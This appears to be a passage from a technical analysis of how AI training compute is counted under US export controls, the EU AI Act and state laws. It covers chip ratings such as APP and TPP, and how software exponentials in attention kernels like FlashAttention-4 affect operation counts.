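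The note then gives the example of a model with a single dense layer that has I inputs and O outputs. One parameter connects each input to each output, so the model has N = I × O parameters. With three inputs and two outputs, N is 6. The forward pass takes N multiply-accumulates, or 2N FLOP, which is 12 in this example. The backward pass takes 2N multiply-accumulates, or 4N FLOP, which is 24. Each item of training data therefore takes 6N FLOP, or 36, and a data set of D items takes 6ND FLOP.

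This is the usual estimate, but it's more than such a small model requires. One of the two products in the backward pass computes the error signal for the previous layer, and a model with one layer has no previous layer, so the strict total is 4ND. In a model with 126 layers of equal size, the same correction would affect at most one layer and lower the count by less than 0.3%. The example suggests that the Bureau wanted exporters to use the conventional formula rather than search for the smallest possible count.

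The example also leaves some doubt about the unit. The threshold is in operations, but the note first counts "multiply accumulate operations" and then converts them to FLOP. If each multiply-accumulate were one operation, the total would be 3ND, and a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10^25 operations and need no licence. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations is the much more natural reading, since the example gives its total in FLOP. However, the note makes the conversion "assuming floating point arithmetic" and gives no factor for integers. An exporter who trained a model with integer arithmetic would have had to assume that the same factor of two applied.

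### Why the count hardly depends on scheduling

The Bureau's example uses only quantities from the model or its data, and none from the chip or the program that divides the work among the chip's units. If an engineer moves some of softmax's exponentials from the special function units to the general-purpose units, the chip executes more multiplications and additions. But the model still requires the same exponentials, so the count under the note stays the same.

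The count should also leave out work repeated through recomputation, such as the seventh matrix product in the attention block from the first section, because a shortage of memory is a hardware limitation and recomputation is a matter of implementation.

The phrase more likely supports a count based on the model, because the note refers to the operations "required" to perform the steps of training and its example uses only the dimensions of the layer. The phrase could also mean that every operation counts, however and wherever a chip performs it. Exporters would then have to include everything the chips executed.

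That leaves open which algorithm determines how many operations are required. Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies two matrices by dividing each into four blocks and using seven block products instead of the usual eight, but more additions. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, one round of the method takes about 12.5% fewer operations than 2mnk. If a developer used it for every matrix product in a run counted as 1.1 × 10^26 operations under that formula, the chips would execute about 9.6 × 10^25.

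The developer could argue that only the smaller number is required, since the matrices and the result are the same. The Bureau could reply that Strassen's method is an implementation of matrix multiplication, so the count must ignore it. The Bureau has the better argument, because its example uses the ordinary method. But the note never states that the ordinary method is the reference, and functions such as the exponential have no single ordinary method.

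The note also limits the count to "relevant" layers and operations without defining the word. It names convolutions and pooling, two steps common in models that process images. Pooling reduces a group of numbers to one, such as their average or maximum. It has no parameters, so an operation can be relevant without them. The attention products in a transformer should then count too, which would add a few per cent to 6ND for the reference run.

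If choosing a maximum in pooling is relevant, finding the largest score in a row of softmax arguably is too, though it matters much less. With a head size of 128, the two attention products take 512 operations per score in the forward pass, while softmax takes about five steps per score. Including softmax would raise the attention part of the count by about 1% and the total by less than 0.1%.

Updating the parameters takes even fewer operations. The note covers "all steps" of training, but its example omits this one. If a developer updates the parameters once every 4 million tokens and each update takes a dozen operations per parameter, the updates add one operation for every two million in 6ND.

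### Operations from other models

The largest increases in a count under the note would have come from its rule on synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's parameters were also unpublished, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it.

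Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. A second, unpublished model of the same size, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, generated 15% of those tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating these 3.75 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The three figures add up to 1.13 × 10^26, so the developer needs a licence. If the second model had generated only 9% of the tokens, the count would have stayed at 6 × 10^25.

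When several unpublished models had supplied the data, the exporter added only the training operations of the model with the highest count. The Bureau of Industry and Security also ruled out counting the same training twice. If model A helped to train B and C, and both helped to train D, then A's operations were counted only once in D's total.

Companies could also build on published models, and needed a licence only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The Bureau didn't make clear whether the 25% referred to the original model's operations or to the combined total. For a published model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a developer could add 3 × 10^25 under the first interpretation and 4 × 10^25 under the second, a difference of a third that is unrelated to hardware.

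A final exclusion could raise the threshold. Entry 4E091 did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model. If that number were 1.5 × 10^26, an unpublished model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence.

Applying this exclusion requires estimating the operations in a hypothetical training run and agreeing on benchmarks for judging whether two models are equally capable. The Bureau let exporters rely on its own guidance, on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or on a formal request for classification. It also specified that the estimate should not fall as algorithms improved. This gave exporters some certainty, but the estimate would still have been much less precise than the operation count for a single dense layer.

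### Whether entry 4E091 still applies

Entry 4E091 no longer applies, and the government never enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, because the department had not completed the steps needed to rescind it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). GAO also found that the department's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

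The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the rescission formal. The regulation took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. According to another law firm's analysis, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the control on model parameters in entry 4E091. The new rule instead controls chip exports and access to chips in foreign data centres, based on the chips' processing performance. It is an interim rule, and the Bureau is accepting comments for 60 days after publication.

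So no exporter has had to defend a count under the technical note, and no official has had to decide what "relevant" means. Another regulator could still copy the note and improve it. But the American thresholds that bind developers today, or will from January, are in state laws that lack comparable instructions.

### Training in integer arithmetic

To test these definitions, suppose a developer trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Matrix products account for 97% of them and use 8-bit integers. The remaining 3%, such as normalisation and parameter updates, use floating-point numbers.

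Under California's law the count is 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. The count is the same under the Diffusion Rule if an integer multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a literal count under it gives 6 × 10^24. The model would therefore be below the European threshold, even though that threshold is ten times lower than the American one.

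There are good arguments against the literal count. Regulators use the threshold to identify capable models, and a model doesn't become less capable because its developer stored the numbers as integers. The Commission's 6PD formula also gives 2 × 10^26 here, since it depends only on the number of parameters and tokens. But "floating-point" has a precise technical meaning, and a company that faces fines under the law can reasonably expect its literal wording to apply.

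Heim and Koessler recommend that laws set thresholds in "operations" rather than FLOP. This small change in wording would settle this case and avoid arguments about a chip that uses its integer circuits to produce floating-point results. But "operations" alone would still include the arithmetic for memory addresses and loop counters. The Diffusion Rule avoids both problems by counting only the mathematical operations that training requires.

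### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It is unclear whether any of them would use a compute threshold or, if so, define how to count operations.

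A definition would matter most under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If Congress or the new regulator set a compute threshold for approval, a disputed count could delay a release. Under California's law, the count mainly affects what a developer must publish and report. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A federal counting method would therefore not automatically apply in California and New York, whose laws leave the method undefined, and a developer close to 10^26 operations might have to justify its figure under more than one law.

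## How export controls rate a chip with several kinds of unit

Export controls limit a chip's peak rate because they apply before anyone has used the chip, when there is no work to count. It therefore doesn't matter which unit will run a particular exponential. But a chip's units have different peak rates, so the regulation has to specify how to combine them into one rating. US officials have used four formulas since 1991, and each treats mixed hardware differently.

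### Adjusted Peak Performance

The formula that officials used from 1991 to 2006 counted arithmetic on short numbers as well as long ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors could by then do short-number arithmetic in bulk, so counting it overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The old formula also failed to separate clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and which the Bureau considered more important to national security. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005.

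The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is a weighted sum over the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate, counting only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. A processor counts as a vector processor if it has at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers.

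The weights are a crude adjustment for utilisation. Vector machines came closer to their peak on the applications that mattered to the government, and the Bureau called the 0.3 weight for other machines a "rough approximation" of their relative performance. A vector machine therefore gets three times the rating of a non-vector machine with the same peak rate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) applies the formula to the NEC SX-8, a supercomputer whose processors contain two kinds of arithmetic circuit. The vector circuits do 8 operations per cycle at 2 GHz, or 0.016 trillion per second, which gives 0.9 × 0.016 = 0.0144 WT. The scalar circuits, which handle one number at a time, do 2 operations per cycle and would add 0.0012 WT at the lower weight. The guide leaves them out because a program could hardly ever keep both kinds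 running at once.

The guide adds the contributions of both chips in a hypothetical server that has an ordinary four-core chip and an attached arithmetic chip. The four cores contribute 0.0096 WT and the attached chip's 64 engines contribute 0.0768 WT, for a total of 0.0864 WT. The general rule is to add the contributions if the machine can use both kinds of circuit together, and otherwise to take the larger.

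This rule is sensible, but someone has to judge which operations a machine can do at once, and on current chips that depends on the program. For example, the attention program by Zadouri and colleagues overlaps work on the matrix units with work on the general-purpose units. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 gives a 64-bit peak of 67 trillion operations per second on the matrix units and 34 trillion on the general-purpose units. At a weight of 0.3, the chip's APP is 20 WT if only the matrix units count and 30 WT if both do. Three H100s combined into one computer would come to 60 WT on the first count, below the 2023 limit of 70 WT for a computer, and 91 WT on the second, above it.

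APP has a more serious weakness as a rating for AI chips. If a processor can't do 64-bit arithmetic, its R is zero, so a chip with only 8-bit and 16-bit units would score zero however fast it trained a model. The Bureau had good reason to ignore short numbers in 2006, but most AI training now uses them.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the Bureau introduced separate controls on AI chips. It rated a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. It did not define "operations", and the state laws on training compute still do not. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition, and one asked whether the wording covered any kind of data processing.

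The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the measure was ambiguous. It considered publishing a guide to the calculation but decided to rewrite the regulation instead. The new measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Exporters add up the result over all the processing units on the chip. Technical notes to the regulation resolve most of the ambiguity in the word "operations".

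Only multiply-accumulates count toward TPP, whether on integers or floating-point numbers. The factor of two counts each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS should match the figure on a data sheet. Exponentials don't count, so special function units add nothing to the rating, and the B300's faster exponentials don't raise its TPP.

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. When a matrix unit multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits, the bit length is 16. Using 32 would double the score.

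Many chips support several number formats. The exporter calculates the TPP for each format and uses the highest result. The peak rate used in each calculation is the highest one the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If the chip has separate rates for dense and sparse matrices, only the dense rate counts. A sparse rate assumes that many of the numbers in a matrix are zero, so the chip can skip them.

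### The score of an H100

NVIDIA's data sheet gives a headline figure of 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit matrix arithmetic on the H100, but this is a sparse rate. The dense rate, which the rule uses, is half that. The table below uses dense rates.

| H100 units and format | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units, 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 |
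| Matrix units, 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 |
| General-purpose units, 32-bit | 67 | 2,144 |
| General-purpose units, 64-bit | 34 | 2,176 |

The H100's TPP is therefore 15,832. The 8-bit and 16-bit formats give the same score because halving the number of bits doubles the rate. On their own, the general-purpose units would score about 2,150, or 14% of the total. (The small difference between their two rows comes from rounding in the data sheet.)

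### The limits

The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The Bureau added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. The following limits apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
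| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau |

Other chips, such as those for gaming, are exempt below 4,800 and need only advance notice above it. The Bureau of Industry and Security can object after it receives a notice, so the process is closer to a fast licence than to a formality. The categories were still in use in June 2026, when the Bureau answered a question about them in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

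The limit of 4,800 is just below the A100's TPP of 4,992, which comes from its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the limit. The H100 needs a licence entirely because of its matrix units. A chip of the same size with only the H100's general-purpose units would fall outside all four rows. With a logic area of 814 square millimetres, its density would be about 2.6, too low for the two rows that start at 1,600, and its TPP would be too low for the other two.

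Manufacturers design chips to fit these limits. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA cut down the H100's design to make the H20 for China. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the H20's TPP as 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a higher limit for chips bound for China and Macau that it had until then refused almost automatically. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter still needs a licence, and the chip must already be on sale in the United States. The Bureau gives NVIDIA's H200 (a version of the H100 with more and faster memory) and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Calculated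 from the sparse rate, the H200's TPP would be about 31,700, well over the limit. The B200 would exceed the limit even at the dense rate. It has 148 processors, each with twice the matrix rate of the H100's, so at the H100's clock speed its TPP would be about 35,500.

The January rule also caps the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product that the exporter has shipped to American customers. Because TPP per chip is the same on both sides, the cap limits the number of chips exported to half the number shipped to American customers. Ambiguity in the definition of TPP therefore doesn't affect the cap, but it can still determine whether the product qualifies.

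### Whether different units add up

Under the notes, exporters sum TPP over "each processing unit on the integrated circuit", but the notes don't define a processing unit. If the term means one of the H100's 132 processors, each rated at its best, the total is 15,832. If the matrix units and the general-purpose units count as separate processing units, the total is 15,832 + 2,144 = 17,976, about 14% more. Unlike APP, TPP has no rule for this situation.

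The Bureau evidently does not add the rates of the two kinds of unit. The data-centre company Introl calculates that the MI325X, with a peak of 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 20,800, which is 200 points below the limit. General-purpose units doing just 6.25 trillion 32-bit operations per second would use up this margin, and the H100's do more than ten times that. If the Bureau added the two rates, the MI325X would exceed the limit, yet the Bureau gives it as an example of a chip that meets it. The instruction to use the highest rate in the manufacturer's brochure also suggests this, because brochures list each kind of unit on its own line.

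The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the regulations define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packaged chips on one circuit board. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones and mounting them together. CSET also notes that a chip's TPP can fall during manufacture, because makers often disable part of a chip when they test and package it. The H100's die, for example, has 144 processors, 12 of which NVIDIA leaves switched off. With all 144 running at the H100's clock speed, the chip's TPP would be about 17,300.

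### The difficulty with CPUs

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary software. The Bureau's list of the kinds of chip the 2023 limits cover doesn't mention CPUs, but the rule doesn't exempt them. In a later analysis, CSET found that a few had already crossed the limits, because designers now build matrix units into CPU cores. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 may need a full licence, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors appear to need advance notice. CSET thinks the Bureau probably didn't intend this.

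Makers of AI chips advertise operations per second, but CPU makers rarely do, so CSET had to calculate the figure for most CPUs by multiplying the operations each core can do per cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed. The clock speed is ambiguous because a CPU has a guaranteed base speed and a higher boost speed, and the Bureau hasn't said which to use. CSET used the all-core boost speed where the maker published one, and the base speed otherwise.

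The choice between base and boost clock speed can decide whether the limits apply. Suppose a CPU has 64 cores, each of which does 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and a logic area of 1,500 square millimetres. At a base speed of 2 GHz, its TPP is about 2,100 and its density 1.4, so the limits don't apply. At a boost speed of 3 GHz, its TPP is about 3,150 and its density 2.1, so the exporter has to give notice before shipping it to China.

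Whether to add units together also matters more for CPUs. On an H100, including the general-purpose units raises the total by only 14%, because the matrix units provide most of the capacity. If a CPU's vector units had half the capacity of its matrix units, adding them would raise its TPP by 50%. Some CPUs have no matrix unit, so their rating depends on the vector units, which differ between similar products. CSET notes that most recent Xeon processors have two of a certain vector unit per core, while the cheapest category has one.

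A manufacturer could also lower the rating by disabling units. CSET expects American companies to do this for the Chinese market and notes that Intel has already disabled a vector feature on one line of CPUs, first through the chip's internal software and later physically. A unit disabled through software might be switched back on, which raises the question of whether it should count. For upgrades that only the manufacturer could unlock, the 2006 guide to APP rated the computer as shipped and again after any upgrade. The notes on TPP don't cover disabled units that could be switched back on.

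### What a peak rating leaves out

In the APP guide, the Bureau said a rating should be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. A peak rate meets these conditions because it depends only on the design of the chip. An achieved rate also depends on software, and according to the guide, better software alone can double a computer's performance on some applications.

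Even calculating a peak rate takes some judgement. In one Sun server in the guide, eight cores share one floating-point unit. The unit can accept a new operation every cycle, but each core has to wait 26 cycles before it sends another addition, so the guide's figure is 8/26 of an operation per cycle. Under TPP, an exporter would start from the manufacturer's claim instead.

The January rule requires an independent laboratory to confirm the TPP of chips in every shipment but doesn't prescribe a test. Running a program on the chip can't establish a theoretical maximum. In the reference run, Meta's H100s each achieved 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, and a laboratory that took this measurement at face value would calculate a TPP of 6,100 to 6,900. To confirm the actual TPP, the laboratory would have to check the number of active units, their width and the highest clock speed.

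TPP also measures nothing outside the arithmetic units. The H100 and the H200 have the same logic die and so the same TPP, but the H200 generates text faster because it has better memory, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out. The bandwidth limit in the January rule partly makes up for this omission.

TPP is even less reliable for comparing chips from different manufacturers. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, or 76% of the H100's. But researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well as the H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The difference could come from memory, software or the choice of task, none of which TPP measures.

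Tom's Hardware describes the H20 as 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work and 34 to 67 times slower in 64-bit scientific work. These figures are probably peak rates taken from data sheets, not speeds measured in running programs, because 6.69 is exactly the ratio of the two chips' TPPs, and 34 and 67 are the H100's 64-bit peaks in trillions of operations per second. The H20 looks about 7 times weaker than the H100 under TPP and up to 67 times weaker under APP, so a chip's rating depends heavily on which arithmetic it includes.

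For the same reason, TPP alone is not enough to calculate a training count. An H100 running at its peak for a year would do 3.1 × 10^22 operations in 16-bit numbers or 6.2 × 10^22 in 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same in both cases. TPP gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, whereas the European annex counts them equally. If the format is known, dividing TPP by the bit length gives the peak rate for the European hardware formula, but the developer still has to supply the hours and the utilisation.

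## Computing exponentials on two different units

Exponentials add nothing to a chip's export rating, but they can limit how fast it computes attention. In the attention block from the first section, a B200 processor takes 1,024 clock cycles to compute the exponentials, as many as it takes for the matrix products.

The matrix units and the units that compute softmax delay each other because softmax needs the scores from the first matrix product, and the second product needs the weights from softmax. NVIDIA explains in a 2026 blog post that its Blackwell matrix units sit idle between the two products. FlashAttention-4, the program by Zadouri and colleagues, reduces the waiting by alternating between two groups of 128 tokens. The matrix units multiply for one group while the other units compute softmax for the second. Even with this overlap, there is no spare time for softmax's other steps,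 because the exponentials alone take as long as the matrix products.

Zadouri and colleagues therefore move some of the exponentials to the general-purpose units. These units have no exponential instruction, so the program has to compute each exponential with ordinary arithmetic.

### Building an exponential from multiplications and additions

The program works with powers of two because a chip stores a floating-point number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. To compute 2^x, the program splits x into a whole number and a fraction between 0 and 1. The steps for x = −2.7 are as follows.

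1. Raise x to −127 if it is lower, since the result would otherwise be too small to store. Here x stays at −2.7.
2. Round x down to a whole number, −3. The program does this by adding a very large constant, which leaves no room for the digits after the point, and then subtracting it again.
3. Subtract to find the fraction: f = −2.7 − (−3) = 0.3.
4. Approximate 2^f with the polynomial 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³, which gives 1.2311.
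5. Multiply by 2^−3 by adding −3 to the stored power of two. The result is 0.15389, which is correct to five decimal places.

Step 4 takes three multiply-accumulates if the program evaluates the polynomial from the inside out, as ((0.0771f + 0.2276)f + 0.6951)f + 1. Step 5 takes only a shift to line up the bits and an integer addition.

The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.009%, roughly 600 times that of the special function unit. The difference hardly matters, because the program then rounds either result to a 16-bit format, which introduces an error of up to 0.39%. After rounding, the two methods agree to within one unit in the last binary digit on 99% of inputs.

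Zadouri and colleagues use the polynomial for only 10 to 25% of the entries in each row of scores and tune the share by experiment. At 25%, the special function units compute 12,288 of the block's exponentials, which takes 768 cycles instead of 1,024. The other 4,096 take nine instructions each, or about 290 cycles in total on the 128 general-purpose units. Computing every exponential with the polynomial would take about 1,150 cycles, longer than using only the special function units. The polynomial also uses more registers, which are already scarce in this program.

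Zadouri and colleagues evaluate the polynomial on general-purpose multiply-add units. *MpFA* (Deng, Fang and Dong, 2026), a paper on a related program, also places it there. Some summaries get this wrong; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, assigns the polynomial to the matrix units.

### How much faster it is

On a B200, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Its forward pass ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a program written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. NVIDIA has since adopted many of its techniques, and Zadouri and colleagues report that the latest version of cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

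Software exponentials account for only a small part of FlashAttention-4's advantage, so most of it must come from other changes, such as the better overlap between units. Robert Hu measured the effect of software exponentials separately in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, using sequences of 4,096 tokens. When the program computed a third of the eligible pairs of exponentials in software during the forward pass, that pass ran 1.2% faster than with every exponential on the special function units. The forward and backward passes together ran only 0.1% faster.

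The figure of 1,613 trillion counts only matrix products. Zadouri and colleagues calculate the operations in a forward pass as 4 × n² × d for each attention head, where n is the sequence length and d the head size, and halve this if tokens attend only to earlier ones. Moving an exponential to another unit doesn't change this count, so it raises the reported FLOP/s only by shortening the time.

### Counting both versions

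An exponential that counts as one operation on the special function unit takes twelve in software: a comparison, three additions or subtractions, six operations in the polynomial, a shift and an integer addition. Only nine of these are floating-point additions, subtractions or multiplications, so a literal reading of the European rule could give a lower count than the Californian rule. A degree-5 polynomial would be more accurate but would add four operations.

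With a head size of 128, each attention score takes 512 matrix operations in the forward pass. In the table below, each software exponential counts as twelve operations. The last column estimates how much the reference run's operation count would have grown if Meta had trained on B200s with this program.

| Exponentials computed in software | Operations on exponentials per score | Increase relative to 512 matrix operations | Increase in the reference run's count |
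|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | none |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 25% | 3.75 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| All | 12 | 2.1% | 0.05% |

The percentages in the last column are small because attention scores account for little of the run's arithmetic. The model has 126 layers with 128 heads each. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each token attends to about 4,096 others on average, which makes 66 million scores per token. Eleven extra operations per score add 730 million operations per token, or 0.03% of the 2.4 trillion given by the 6ND formula. The long sequences at the end of training raise the share for the whole run to about 0.05%, assuming they all had the full 131,072 tokens.

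These figures cover only the forward pass, where Zadouri and colleagues use the polynomial. The backward pass computes the exponentials again. If it also computed them all in software, and the count included scores that tokens are not allowed to use, the increase would reach about 0.2%, far below the 5% that the AI Office's April draft allowed for approximations. An increase of that size could affect whether a threshold applies only if the run's total compute were within a fraction of a per cent of the threshold.

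Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, divide the work differently on the same chip. When all tokens attend to each other and the head size is 128, their program computes every exponential with a shorter approximation that takes about six operations per score. When tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, it leaves every exponential on the special function units. Computing an exponential on this chip can therefore take one, nearly four or about six operations per score, depending on the program and the kind of attention.

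### Operations and time

Non-matrix work accounts for a much larger share of running time than of operations. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured both shares while training one layer of BERT, an early transformer, on NVIDIA's V100 chip.

| Kind of work | Share of operations | Share of run time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Softmax and normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
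| Other element-by-element work | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Non-matrix operations were 0.2% of the total but took 39% of the time, so on average each took about 300 times as long as a matrix operation. The main reason was the time spent moving data to and from memory, rather than slow arithmetic, since softmax does only a few operations on each number it reads. Programs like FlashAttention-4 avoid much of this movement by keeping the scores on the chip, so the V100 figures don't describe current training.

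More recently, Deng and colleagues measured an attention program on a Blackwell chip while it processed a prompt, rather than during training. With 16-bit numbers, the two matrix products took 1,024 of the 1,707 cycles for each block, or 60%. With 4-bit numbers in one product and 8-bit numbers in the other, they took 384 of 1,235 cycles, or 31%. Softmax then took 48% of the time, and its exponentials alone took 417 cycles, more than both matrix products together. Deng and colleagues found these softmax times by switching off one stage after another and measuring how much faster the program ran.

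In the faster version, softmax accounted for nearly half the running time but less than 2% of the operations. Both versions used the same number of matrix operations, if a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

This is why a count based on peak rate and time changes far more than a count of operations. Suppose the special function units take 1,024 cycles to compute all 16,384 exponentials of a block while the matrix units wait. Multiplying those cycles by the peak rate gives 8.4 million operations, or 512 per exponential. If the general-purpose units compute a quarter of the exponentials at the same time, the wait falls to 768 cycles and the count drops by 2.1 million. That drop is almost 50 times as large as the change in the number of operations the chip actually executes, which rises by about 45,000.

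In practice much of this work overlaps, so the change in time is smaller. In Hu's test, the forward pass of attention took about 1.2% less time, which lowered the count based on peak rate by the same percentage. Ivanov and colleagues made larger changes, combining steps and rearranging data in memory, and trained the whole BERT model 1.19 times as fast. The model's mathematics stayed the same, but multiplying peak rate by time would have given a count 16% lower.

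Stashuk and colleagues give a similar example on the B200. When all tokens attend to each other, their forward pass is 13% faster than FlashAttention-4's, which lowers a count based on peak rate and time by 11.5%. The longer arithmetic for exponentials adds only about 0.4% to the operations executed, and their program saves some operations elsewhere. The faster method is less accurate. Its approximate exponentials are 4 to 7% too high. Most of this error cancels when softmax divides by the sum, but the largest relative error in one set of gradients (the signals used to adjust the parameters) is about six times FlashAttention-4's. In most language models, tokens attend only to earlier ones, and in that case the forward pass is 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's.

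### Polynomials for other functions

Hu also replaced three other functions, sigmoid, tanh and SiLU, with polynomials computed on the general-purpose units. Sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. SiLU, which is common in feed-forward layers, multiplies a number by its sigmoid. The table shows how much faster a complete training step became, and how the loss changed in separate runs of about 100 billion tokens. A positive change in loss means the model with the polynomial predicted its training data less well.

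| Function replaced | Training step faster by | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU in an ordinary transformer | 2.7% | +0.079 |
| Tanh, used to limit attention scores | 2.9% | +0.003 |
| Sigmoid, used instead of softmax | 0.3% | −0.107 |
| SiLU in a mixture-of-experts model | 8.0% | +0.003 |

For SiLU, the choice of unit changes the operation count even less than it does for softmax. In the reference run, each SiLU in a feed-forward layer goes with three sets of 16,384 parameters, which take 98,304 matrix operations per token in the forward pass. Ten extra operations for the SiLU would add 0.01%.

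The change in time is large enough to cause an error in the European hardware formula. Suppose a developer measures a utilisation of 40% and then installs the faster SiLU in a mixture-of-experts model. If steps become 8% faster, utilisation rises to 43.2%. If the developer keeps using 40% for the rest of the run, they would undercount the compute for that part by 7.4%, even though the model and the number of tokens are the same.

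Hu made only one pair of runs for each function, so some of the differences in loss could be chance, but they raise the question of whether an approximation still computes the same model. FlashAttention-4's exponential is so close to the exact one that it is reasonable to treat it as another way of computing the same model. Hu's polynomials are less accurate. When he replaced SiLU with a polynomial in a trained model, Qwen2.5 7B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 8.7 to 198. With a polynomial fitted by a standard method, it rose to about 299,000. The same kind of replacement made almost no difference in another model, Qwen3 30B-A3B.

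If a developer trains with such a polynomial from the start, it is arguably part of the model's mathematics, so its multiplications and additions are model FLOP. Those operations are an implementation detail if the polynomial is only used to approximate SiLU. The difference in the count is tiny, but the correct description isn't clear from the definition of model FLOP.

### Faster exponentials in newer chips

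Software exponentials are useful only while the special function units are slow relative to the matrix units. At a head size of 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential. The table shows how many 16-bit matrix operations each chip can do in the time it takes to compute one exponential, based on the rates in the first section.

| Chip | Matrix operations per exponential |
|---|---|
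| H100 | 256 |
| B200 | 512 |
| B300 | 256 |
| Rubin, 32-bit exponentials | 512 |
| Rubin, 16-bit exponentials | 256 |

The exponentials take as long as the matrix products at 512 but only half as long at 256, where an engineer has much less reason to move them to another unit. In NVIDIA's test, special function units of the B300's design computed about 10 trillion 32-bit exponentials per second, compared with 4.9 trillion for those of the B200's. NVIDIA also reports that the forward pass became about 35% faster with 8-bit numbers, so an operation count based on time would fall by about 26% for the same work at the same peak rate.

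On Rubin, the ratio for 32-bit exponentials is back at 512, so programs that use them may benefit from the polynomial again. A developer who moved the same training run from a B200 to a B300 and then to Rubin could have good reason to change the share of software exponentials with each move, which would change the number of executed operations.

### Counts that depend on the data

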